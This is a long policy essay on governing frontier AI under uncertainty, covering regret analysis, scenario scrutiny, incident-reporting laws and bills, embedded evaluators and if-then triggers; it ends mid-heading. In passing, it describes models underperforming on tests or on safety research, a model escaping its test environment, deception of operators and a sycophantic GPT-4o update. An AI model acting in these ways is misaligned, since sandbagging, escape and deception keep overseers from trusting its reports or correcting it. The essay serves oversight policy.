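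It grew out of an argument at RAND during the Falklands War in 1982. Some analysts there had built detailed computer simulations of combat, and skeptical colleagues challenged them to predict the war while the British fleet was still on its two-month voyage south. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The skeptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions no one trusted.

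Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, set out an answer. A model that is too poor to predict the future may still be good enough to show what would make a plan fail. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Propose a policy. Agree on what it should achieve, which facts are uncertain, and how the policy and those facts combine to produce a result.
2. Run it through many futures, often thousands, each with a different combination of assumptions.
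3. Find the futures in which the policy fails and work out what they have in common.
4. Amend the policy to deal with those failures, and check what the amendment costs in the other futures.
5. Repeat until the government can accept the failures that remain.

Robalino and Lempert used an early version of this method in 2000 to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how quickly firms learn about new equipment from one another. They assembled 1,611 sets of inputs that all reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000 but produced emissions for the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten. They tested four policies in all of these futures, whereas a forecaster would have had to pick one future or average them. A combination of taxes and subsidies proved robust.

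In the invented example, preparing fails when take-off arrives and the agency is slow. Suppose the policy is amended so that the legislature debates the licensing rule now and the rule takes effect automatically after a specified test result. This increases the loss if progress slows, because a false alarm could impose licensing unnecessarily. If the losses are 15, 22 and 100, the maximum regret is 20, the same as for preparing in time, but the policy no longer depends on how fast the agency can write a rule.

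On the next run, officials would look for new ways the policy could fail. For instance, a model might recognize the test and underperform, so that the rule never took effect. The result would be much like waiting, with a loss approaching 200. Officials might then add a second trigger that doesn't depend on the test, such as a serious incident, before running the policy again.

Analysts who use the method often apply a looser test than the regret rule. They set a tolerable level of regret and count the futures in which a policy stays below it. With a limit of 25 in the original table, preparing passes in all three futures, while licensing and waiting each pass in two. This test keeps one extreme future from determining the choice. But it counts licensing's regret of 30 and waiting's regret of 120 as equal failures, so officials should always look at the size of the failures as well as their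 number.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this kind of stress test for AI. He argues that governments that insist on a forecast first either get stuck debating assumptions or agree on a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. The method doesn't remove the disagreement, but it may show that much of it doesn't affect the decision, as with the officials who said 10 and 40 percent.

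### Low-regret measures

Some measures are worth taking without any of this arithmetic, because they cost little or pay for themselves even if the feared future never comes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank known as IFP, proposed 23 such measures in August 2026. They concern AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. IFP thinks the danger is uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and proposes that any measure taken now should meet five criteria:

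1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

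Only the third criterion is about regret in the sense used above. The others limit side effects. A measure can pass the third and fail one of the others, as a cheap licensing office would if it let the largest companies shut out their rivals.

IFP considers that all 23 recommendations meet its criteria. That is easier to accept for some than for others.

Biosecurity is the clearest fit. IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on a warning system that would look for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing genetic material from travelers, wastewater and patients. Experts still dispute how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon. But the system would also detect natural outbreaks, so the country would benefit even if AI gave novices no help. The system would not restrict any AI company, and it seems unlikely to put a cautious one at a disadvantage.

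IFP's recommendation to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and 184 staff also does well. That is about 25 cents per American, and the government needs people who can test the AI it buys even if progress slows. The recommendation may fall short on the fifth criterion. IFP would let the center place staff inside frontier developers, pay for some of the developers' safety work and advise on export controls. An office with all those roles could become too close to the companies it assesses, so Congress should probably separate the staff who award contracts from those who report on risks. Later costs may also be higher, since $84 million is a minimum.

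Verification technology, which would let companies or governments check how others use their AI chips, is a riskier investment. IFP proposes shared testing equipment, which might cost tens of millions of dollars, and says that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. If no one ever wants an agreement to limit AI, much of the money will be wasted, though companies could still use the technology to assure one another that they had not trained on dangerous virology data. The measure does best on the fourth criterion, because a cautious company can more easily hold back if it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

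Tighter controls on chip exports to China are poorly suited to a situation where the probability of danger is disputed. Chips run hospital software as well as automated AI research, so the controls also restrict harmless uses. They are designed to slow the spread of existing AI in China, and they restrict careful Chinese developers as much as reckless ones. If the danger proves small, the United States will have lost sales and strained its relationship with China, which IFP also wants to use for talks on managing AI risks.

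IFP argues that tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could improve safety. It estimates that the US has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months in models. Tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundred times and add several months to the lead, which the US could use for safety work. IFP also sees broader national security benefits. But the safety argument works only if American companies spend the extra months on safety, and they might just as easily use the chips to move faster. Export controls may still be a good policy, but a government should not count them as low-regret, because adopting them is a substantial bet on how its own companies will behave.

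### Scenario scrutiny

A table of losses can look convincing even if no one has thought through how the policy would work. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any company or government is failing to do something obviously in its interest. The policy has a problem if the story can't be written without a lucky break or a rival that cooperates for no clear reason.

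Unlike in scenario planning, the policy comes first, and the story exists only to test it.

The AI Futures Project caught a mistake of its own by writing a story in which the US and China agreed to pause development before AI could outperform the best human programmers. The group realized that neither country would trust such an agreement without verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added a crash program to develop that technology to an earlier part of the story, and moved verification up its list of real policy priorities.

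They also test legal liability for AI companies. In their story, a leading developer has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it isn't sure the system shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The developer may lose control of the system if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. A liability law passed the year before does little to settle which it should choose. The law might have prevented some risky products earlier, which could be reason enough to pass it, but anyone who fears such a race needs another policy as well.

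"Win the race to AGI" is no better as a strategy, because it leaves out the most important part, which is what the country would do with its lead. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who raises this question about a one-year lead. The country might sabotage its rival's program, sell the rival the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until the rival caught up.

The same test applies to the policy of preparing. Suppose a developer tells an agency on March 1 that its new model has begun finding serious flaws in banking software. The agency's own testers confirm this on March 12. The agency's new powers apply to "critical" capabilities, but the developer has rated the model one level lower, and the lawyers take two weeks to decide whose rating counts. The developer launches the model on March 28, but the minister doesn't sign the order until April 9.

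The agency had the staff, information and legal power to act, but it was still 12 days late because the statute didn't say who decides. Adjusting a loss figure from 100 to 110 would not have revealed that problem. A one-page story takes little time to write, and a ministry could reasonably require one with every major AI proposal.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers may argue about incidental details, that busy officials may not read the story at all, and that writers can become too attached to a future they have described so thoroughly. Passing the test shows only that a policy could work in one plausible future, so the project recommends writing several stories with different starting points. It has since applied the method at length in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario about delaying superintelligence. Lawfare reports that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, has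 already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

### How the methods can mislead

The most obvious weakness is that someone has to invent the loss figures. No one knows whether the loss from late action would be 120, 160 or 400. Officials can partly deal with this by asking how wrong a figure would have to be to change the decision. Preparing has 10 units less regret than licensing, which is a thin margin for invented data. Waiting has 90 units more regret than licensing, so the case against waiting is much more secure than the case for preparing over licensing.

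Regret also depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose someone adds a complete ban, with losses of 90, 50 and 20. The lowest loss in a take-off falls from 80 to 20, so every other policy's regret there rises by 60. Preparing's maximum regret becomes 80 and licensing's becomes 60. The ban has a maximum regret of 90, so it is not chosen, but adding it changes the choice from preparing to licensing. An official who wanted a particular answer could get it by proposing an option that no one would adopt. Officials should therefore scrutinize the list of candidates as closely as the numbers, and check whether the choice stays the same when they drop each of the losing options.

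Leaving out possible futures causes a similar problem. The table has no column for a government that uses its new powers against its critics, or for very capable AI that most organizations barely use. Each could change the result, and the table can only show whether a policy is robust against the futures it includes. Sharing work between ministries can make this worse. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal to build software for this kind of analysis, warns that organizations that adapt the same model might all fail in the same way.

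Permanent losses are even harder to handle. If take-off could kill most people, a loss of 200 is far too low, and raising it quickly changes the answer. If every loss in the take-off column is multiplied by more than 1.5, licensing beats preparing on regret. Multiplying them by ten lowers the crossover probability from 43 to 7 percent. With large enough losses, the other columns barely affect the choice. Some people will think that is correct. Others will object that a story about extinction could then justify almost any restriction, however weak the evidence for it. The arithmetic can't settle this, but it shows that the dispute is about how bad and how likely the worst outcome is, not about the cost of licensing.

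Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, start from the premise that developing a technology can be irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. In their mathematical model, a developer learns privately whether its technology is dangerous and decides how far to continue. The regulator cannot see what the developer learns and would prefer to stop earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer may be learning.

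The regulator should impose a fixed charge to begin development, no further charge as it proceeds, and a hard limit on how far it can go. Below the limit, the developer is free to respond to bad news, and if it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit is needed because the developer may continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. This can happen when disasters are rare but enormous, since each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research can fail, with no bound on the damage. The regulator can move the limit, but only when it learns something itself.

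This theoretical result assumes that a regulator can measure how far development has gone and enforce the limit, and it leaves out liability after the fact. Still, it supports light rules up to a stated point and a firm stop there, a combination that the invented table doesn't include. It also gives governments a reason to pay for their own experts, since a regulator that learns nothing has no good grounds for moving the limit.

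Critics can fairly object that "robust" makes a political choice sound like a technical one. The figure of 30 for licensing under slow progress might combine lost profits with deaths from delayed medicines, and someone had to decide how many pounds a death was worth. If the treasury thought those losses were half as bad, the figure and licensing's maximum regret would both fall to 15, and licensing would have the lowest maximum regret. The choice of rule is also a value judgment, since minimizing regret suits a government that would hate to look back on a large, avoidable mistake, while minimizing the worst case suits one that cares mostly about survival.

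The method's defenders largely accept this. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, treats expert analysis as one input into society's "value-laden decisions" and wants the people affected to take part in the analysis. That is a good answer if they do take part. A ministry should at least publish its table with separate figures for deaths, money and civil liberties, so that readers with different priorities can recalculate the total.

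### Has anyone done this for AI?

No one seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* reports no knowledge of one, either finished or in progress. Mengesha argues for the approach but does not carry it out. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) designs a framework meant to stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, but says the framework has not been tested. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to national security, arguing that the US should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes.

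Planning for advanced AI lacks the established models that climate policy has. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses competing models of how emissions affect the climate and the economy. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model but not across models, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. As its title indicates, allowing for the possibility that a model is wrong leads to faster emissions cuts. Yet *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* concludes that even in this field, with its decades of models, no method gives policymakers a unique answer.

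No accepted model connects an AI licensing rule to the chance of a disaster, so simulating 10,000 futures would mostly multiply guesses. A ministry can do a smaller analysis in a few days with a spreadsheet of 18 futures, which combine three speeds of AI progress, three government response times and two levels of cooperation from other countries. Officials could fill in rough losses for four or five policies in each future and note who disagrees with each figure. They could then look for figures that would change the choice of policy if revised, since those are worth spending money to estimate better.

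## Getting information out of the companies

Many of the losses in such a spreadsheet depend on facts that only frontier developers have, such as how much of their research AI already does. Even the developers don't know some of the most important facts. In the United States, apart from a few duties under state law, developers still decide how much to share with the government.

### What a government needs to know

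IFP, the think tank that proposed the 23 measures, sorts the information into five categories. It designed them for automated AI research, but they work for most kinds of AI planning. The table gives an example from each category and shows roughly who has that information at the end of 2026.

| Category | Example | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | How much recent progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods | Benchmark scores are public. The breakdown is mostly confidential, and companies may know it only roughly. |
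| Capabilities that matter for AI research | How well a model chooses which experiments to run | Some results are public, but no one has a good measure of research judgment. |
| What each company has automated | How often a person checks the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones | Confidential, except for what companies choose to publish. |
| Risk management and incidents | What has gone wrong with models used inside the company | Safety frameworks are public. Many incidents are confidential, and some are unknown to the company. |
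| Model behavior specifications | Which instructions a model should refuse | OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. How reliably their models follow them is partly unknown. |

According to IFP, companies have no legal duty to disclose the vast majority of this. It wants them to publish information on capabilities and automation voluntarily. Companies used to be more open, and as recently as 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail. IFP thinks the security risk would be manageable, because frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand most industry-wide technical trends. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and behavior specifications.

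Voluntary publication is a weak basis for planning. A company can pick the measure that suits it and change it the next quarter, so officials can't compare companies or track one over time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on the automation of their research, and again whenever something material changes.

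Reporting to the government in confidence is probably the better arrangement for figures about a single company. Suppose five developers report that AI designs 10, 15, 15, 20 and 60 percent of their experiments. The government could publish the median, 15 percent, without identifying any company, and send its own staff to visit the one that reported 60 percent.

### What is law, what is a bill and what is a promise

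Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of December 2 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The binding duties on AI companies come from individual U.S. states and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

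The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. IFP concludes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July intrusion into Hugging Face, in which no one was physically hurt.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office. The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk," and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days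 for these reports, depending on the harm.

The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a company to decide that something was an incident. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has less power over a model that an American developer uses only internally.

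The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would create federal duties that increase with a company's size. Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to hire an outside auditor annually and send the department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A company that had spent at least $10 billion would need a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to its unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Both spending tiers also have a minimum revenue.

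This bill would count loss of control and theft of a model as incidents even if no one was hurt. But it does not define "loss of control," so companies could disagree about whether they had to report a model that left its test environment for an hour.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another House bill, would give developers seven days to report but cover much more. It would include a model's attempts to evade oversight or deceive its operators, and dangerous capabilities even if no one had used them. One reportable capability is speeding up or automating AI research without prompting, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The bill also covers near misses, where only luck prevented serious harm. For example, a developer would have to report that a model gave a user a working attack on a water utility, even if the user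 turned out to be a harmless hobbyist. Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of any report involving an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days for other reports.

The AI Incident Reporting Act was introduced on June 25 (GovInfo, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and the FRONTIER Act went to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

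The FRONTIER Act is likely to return in a different form. The July version would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, including those of California and New York, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On November 19 Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still unreleased ten days later. A ministry or company planning for 2027 should therefore assume that the state laws will stay in force.

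On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise that Trump called morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's four commitments: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

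On December 3 the White House announced that the companies would have their internal teams and external auditors in place by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees "will aim to" review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures may improve safety inside the companies, but none of the four commitments requires a company to report anything to the government, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

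| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What companies report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Critical incidents, narrowly defined; risks from internal use | State emergency office: 15 days for incidents, usually every three months for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 1, 2027 | Critical incidents | State: 72 hours |
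| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents; documents on request | EU AI Office: without undue delay |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee | Critical incidents, more broadly defined; risks from internal use | Commerce Department: 72 hours for incidents, normally every three months for internal use |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, in committee | Incidents, dangerous capabilities and near misses | Commerce Department: 7 days |
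| White House Accord | Promise | Results of controls and audits | The company's own board |

### Improvised leverage

A government with no legal right to information may use its other powers to get it. In May 2026, companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June reportedly followed a dispute over the government's access to the company's models.

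Export controls are a poor way to get information because they restrict who may receive a technology without giving officials the right to examine it. In this case, customers also lost a product because of an argument they had no part in. Companies struggled to understand what the government wanted. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that developers and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of transparency, and that its civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating. A developer that has seen a rival treated this way may decide to share as little as possible.

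The AI Incident Reporting Act takes a more proportionate approach. It would let the Commerce Department subpoena records and witnesses to check whether a company was complying, and fine the company up to $2 million for each day of a violation. This would give the company a strong reason to cooperate without taking its product away from customers.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order when the model itself is the danger. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground, though an agency might still try to use export controls by citing a different one. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary newly found an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

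### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed and so cannot report. In 2025 OpenAI's own tests failed to catch that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that external experts might have spotted the problem.

Government testing depends on having enough testers. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that under this proposal the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. If each evaluation occupied three teams for a month and the center had six teams, it could evaluate two models a month. If developers finished four models in October, they could release two of them without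 a completed evaluation and still be following the rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which goes further than occasional testing. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

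Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a government agency and a bank can't end their access, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. But METR can publish its findings, while an examiner's findings about a bank normally stay secret. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up reached forecasters and the public, which might not have happened if the examination had been confidential.

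A government could make these arrangements much more useful without running them. It could require companies to tell the government within a day if an evaluator loses access, and to send it unredacted copies of any reports they redact. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar rule for developers' own published reports. Publication delays should also be limited, because a model could easily be out of use by the time a finding about it is published two months late.

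### Employees who come forward

Employees often know about a problem before their company is willing to acknowledge it. SB 53 protects staff who reasonably believe that their employer's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. At the US federal level there is only a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, which would also protect people who report security vulnerabilities and dangers to public safety, according to IFP.

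The FRONTIER Act would open a confidential channel through which anyone, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident to the government. But the Act would not protect an employee whose employer identified her and fired her for making a report. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that the bill's sponsors took it from a longer draft and dropped that draft's whistleblower protections. Commerce would have to review every report from a developer, but not those from the public.

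A Utah bill sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia would have set stronger terms, giving whistleblowers a right to sue and requiring incident reports within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable," and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back in the coming session.

### Reporting what no one understands

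A duty to report known dangers doesn't cover the dangers companies don't know about. Under both House bills, the reporting period starts when the developer reasonably believes that something reportable has happened. OpenAI noticed the July intrusion late, so a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 21 or 22, about when the company disclosed it publicly anyway.

A duty to report problems can also reward companies for not looking for them. Suppose one developer monitors all its internal use of a model and reports 30 problems, while another monitors a tenth of its use and reports 4. The second looks much safer, but if the rest of its use is similar, it has had about 40 problems in total.

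Problems also go unreported when staff have noticed something strange but don't know what it means. When OpenAI's researchers found Astra oddly unhelpful with safety research, they had little reason to call this a critical safety incident or to say the model was deceiving them.

A legislature could cover both gaps with a duty along these lines:

1. A frontier developer keeps a log of model behavior that its staff did not expect and cannot explain, whether it occurs in training, testing, internal use or a released product.
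2. If the developer has not found the cause within seven days, it sends the entry to the responsible agency. This applies only if the behavior has happened more than once, could have affected people or systems outside the company, or makes the model's work less trustworthy.
3. At least seven days before releasing a model, the developer sends the agency every unresolved entry about it.
4. The developer does not have to decide whether the behavior is dangerous, and no one may use an entry as proof of fault.
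5. Every three months, a named executive signs a statement of how the company looked for such behavior, what share of internal use it monitored, and how long each problem went unnoticed.

OpenAI first noticed Astra's behavior on August 20. Under this duty, the agency would have heard about it by August 27, a week before the launch. Even in that short time, the agency could have asked OpenAI to compare the model's performance on safety research with its performance on other research, as the company later did, or at least warned other government users not to rely on the model for safety work.

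The July intrusion would not have appeared in the log while it was happening, because no one at OpenAI had noticed it. No reporting duty can fully solve that problem. But the signed statement would show which companies were slow to notice such incidents, and a company that monitored a tenth of its internal use would have to disclose that.

Employees who report problems would also be better protected. Someone who finds a model's behavior strange may not be able to show a reasonable belief in catastrophic danger, as SB 53 requires. Showing that a manager removed an entry from a log is much easier, and the removal would clearly break the law.

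### What the duty would cost

The most likely failure is that the agency receives more reports than it can assess. If five developers each sent 40 entries a month and each entry took half a day to assess, the agency would need about five people to keep up. If cautious lawyers forwarded every automated alert, it might receive 50,000 a month. At ten minutes each, these would occupy more than 50 people, who would learn very little from them. The reporting of suspicious transactions has had this problem for years, because banks often file reports mainly to protect themselves.

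The conditions in the second clause are meant to keep the number down, and an agency should be able to tighten them. The agency should also have its staff in place before the duty begins. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the duties that bill would give a new office, including reviewing every incident and risk report from developers and licensing the verifiers. The office would have 180 days to write the rules and set up the reporting channels.

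Another drawback is that engineers may stop writing things down. If a log could later appear in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would tell staff to discuss odd behavior by phone. The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this by barring the use of its reports as evidence against the developer that submitted them. A victim could still sue using information obtained another way. That seems a fair compromise, but the bill also prevents governments from using the information to regulate that developer. It makes an exception for responding to a risk to national security or public safety, and it is unclear which clause would apply if an agency used a report to impose a new restriction. A legislature should settle this before it relies on such reports to trigger any government action.

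Confidentiality also keeps information from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go confidentially to the Commerce Department. Congress would get an annual summary with the companies' names removed, with the first due in January 2028. Yet when the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin said that a model breaking out of its test environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

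Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that safety-critical information should reach industry and civil society as well as government. If a training method has produced a model that quietly does poor work, rival developers need to know before they use the same method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* suggests a useful compromise, announcing that a company has reached a major new capability without revealing how. A hospital could then start preparing for better hackers. Rivals would still learn that the capability is possible, so an agency should be able to delay the announcement briefly.

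The last drawback is that a government database of unexplained behavior at every frontier developer would reveal the weaknesses of the world's most capable models, and foreign intelligence services would try hard to steal it. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials who need the information. It would be safer to send the agency only a short description of each entry and keep the technical details on the company's premises, where inspectors could read them. The same bill lets developers impose a similar rule on their auditors. For government inspectors, the law would also need to require companies to preserve the records and open them within hours, or the details might be unavailable when the agency urgently needed them.

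## Setting triggers and agreeing responses in advance

A government that gets good information from developers can still lose months arguing about how to respond. Setting triggers lets officials have that argument earlier, in a calmer period. They agree in writing that if someone observes X, then Y follows, and they do this before they know which company will reach X first or how much money it will have at stake.

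### From company promises to public rules

AI companies already use this form. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Each framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have in place if a model develops them. Mengesha finds that the companies firmly promise to halt or withhold deployment if the safeguards are missing, and that the frameworks name the bodies that decide.

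Flood planners also set triggers and agree responses in advance. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal flooding, sets out several possible sequences of works, called adaptive pathways, rather than depending on one forecast of how far the sea will rise this century. Officials track indicators such as sea level to decide when to move from one stage to the next.

Suppose a city's flood barrier will stop being adequate once the sea has risen 60 centimeters, and a replacement takes 30 years to design and build. If the sea rises 8 millimeters a year, it will rise 24 centimeters during the work, so the city must start when the rise reaches 36 centimeters. At 12 millimeters a year, it must start at 24 centimeters. The planners therefore have to track the rate of rise as well as the level. AI planners can use the same calculation, but their job is harder because AI changes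 much faster than the sea and companies control some of the measurements planners need.

One weakness of a company's own framework is that the company decides whether it has crossed a threshold. After METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic was progressing, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed already, as thezvi reports. Right or wrong, her assessment did not bind Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood "in the coming weeks," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

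Mengesha also points out that Anthropic's proposals allow a company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. That is understandable for one company, but if every company has such a clause, one developer that passes the threshold without the safeguards allows all the others to lower theirs.

A government can set the same numerical threshold for all developers to plan around, and attach a response that applies to every developer without needing anyone's consent. Mengesha cites experiments, modeled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay, even among players who wanted to cooperate. With a legal threshold, each developer would know when its rivals would have to act, though it still wouldn't know where the real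 danger begins.

Mengesha's own proposal is less forceful. A public authority would keep a register of dated if-then plans from developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies, and look for gaps between the plans. Those who failed to act on their plans might forfeit a bond. The register would help them coordinate, since a power company may want to know what a cloud provider will do in an emergency. But each participant would still choose its own thresholds, so a legislature should set the thresholds for the most serious dangers itself.

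### What to measure

| Possible trigger | How early the warning comes | How a company could game it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the model exists | Get the same ability from less computing power | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Test results | Usually weeks or months before release | Test an early version, or test it half-heartedly | The developer, and outside testers with access |
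| Share of AI R&D done by AI | Possibly before abilities jump | Reclassify the work | The developer, and evaluators inside it |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong, though sometimes before serious harm | Monitor less, or define "incident" narrowly | The developer and the victims |
| Economic data | Months or years after companies adopt a system | Hardly at all | The national statistics agency |

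Computing power is the easiest of these to check and gives the earliest warning, but its link to ability is getting weaker. Between January and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this rise came largely without larger training runs. Computing power is still a sensible way to decide which companies have to report at all.

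Test results follow ability more closely, and people can sometimes predict them well. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recalls that in early 2025 researchers expected scores on a software engineering test to rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year or so. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for Mythos, so a trigger set on that test would have caused few surprises. However, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns that forecasters most want to know how close AI is to doing AI research itself, but rely on different trends that are easy to measure.

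In July 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, co-chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argued for watching hacking ability because new capabilities may become visible in cybersecurity before they show up in benchmarks. There are good reasons to expect this, since a hacking attempt either works or it doesn't, real targets are much more varied than test questions, and people outside the company that built the system can count the software flaws it finds.

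Events in 2026 support the council only in part. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws but close to it on a broader index, so a jump in hacking ability may not mean that other abilities have jumped too. Developers can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as hacking. A cyber trigger should therefore activate cyber defenses immediately and prompt closer testing of other abilities, but it would be a poor basis for declaring that AGI had arrived.

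### The timing sum
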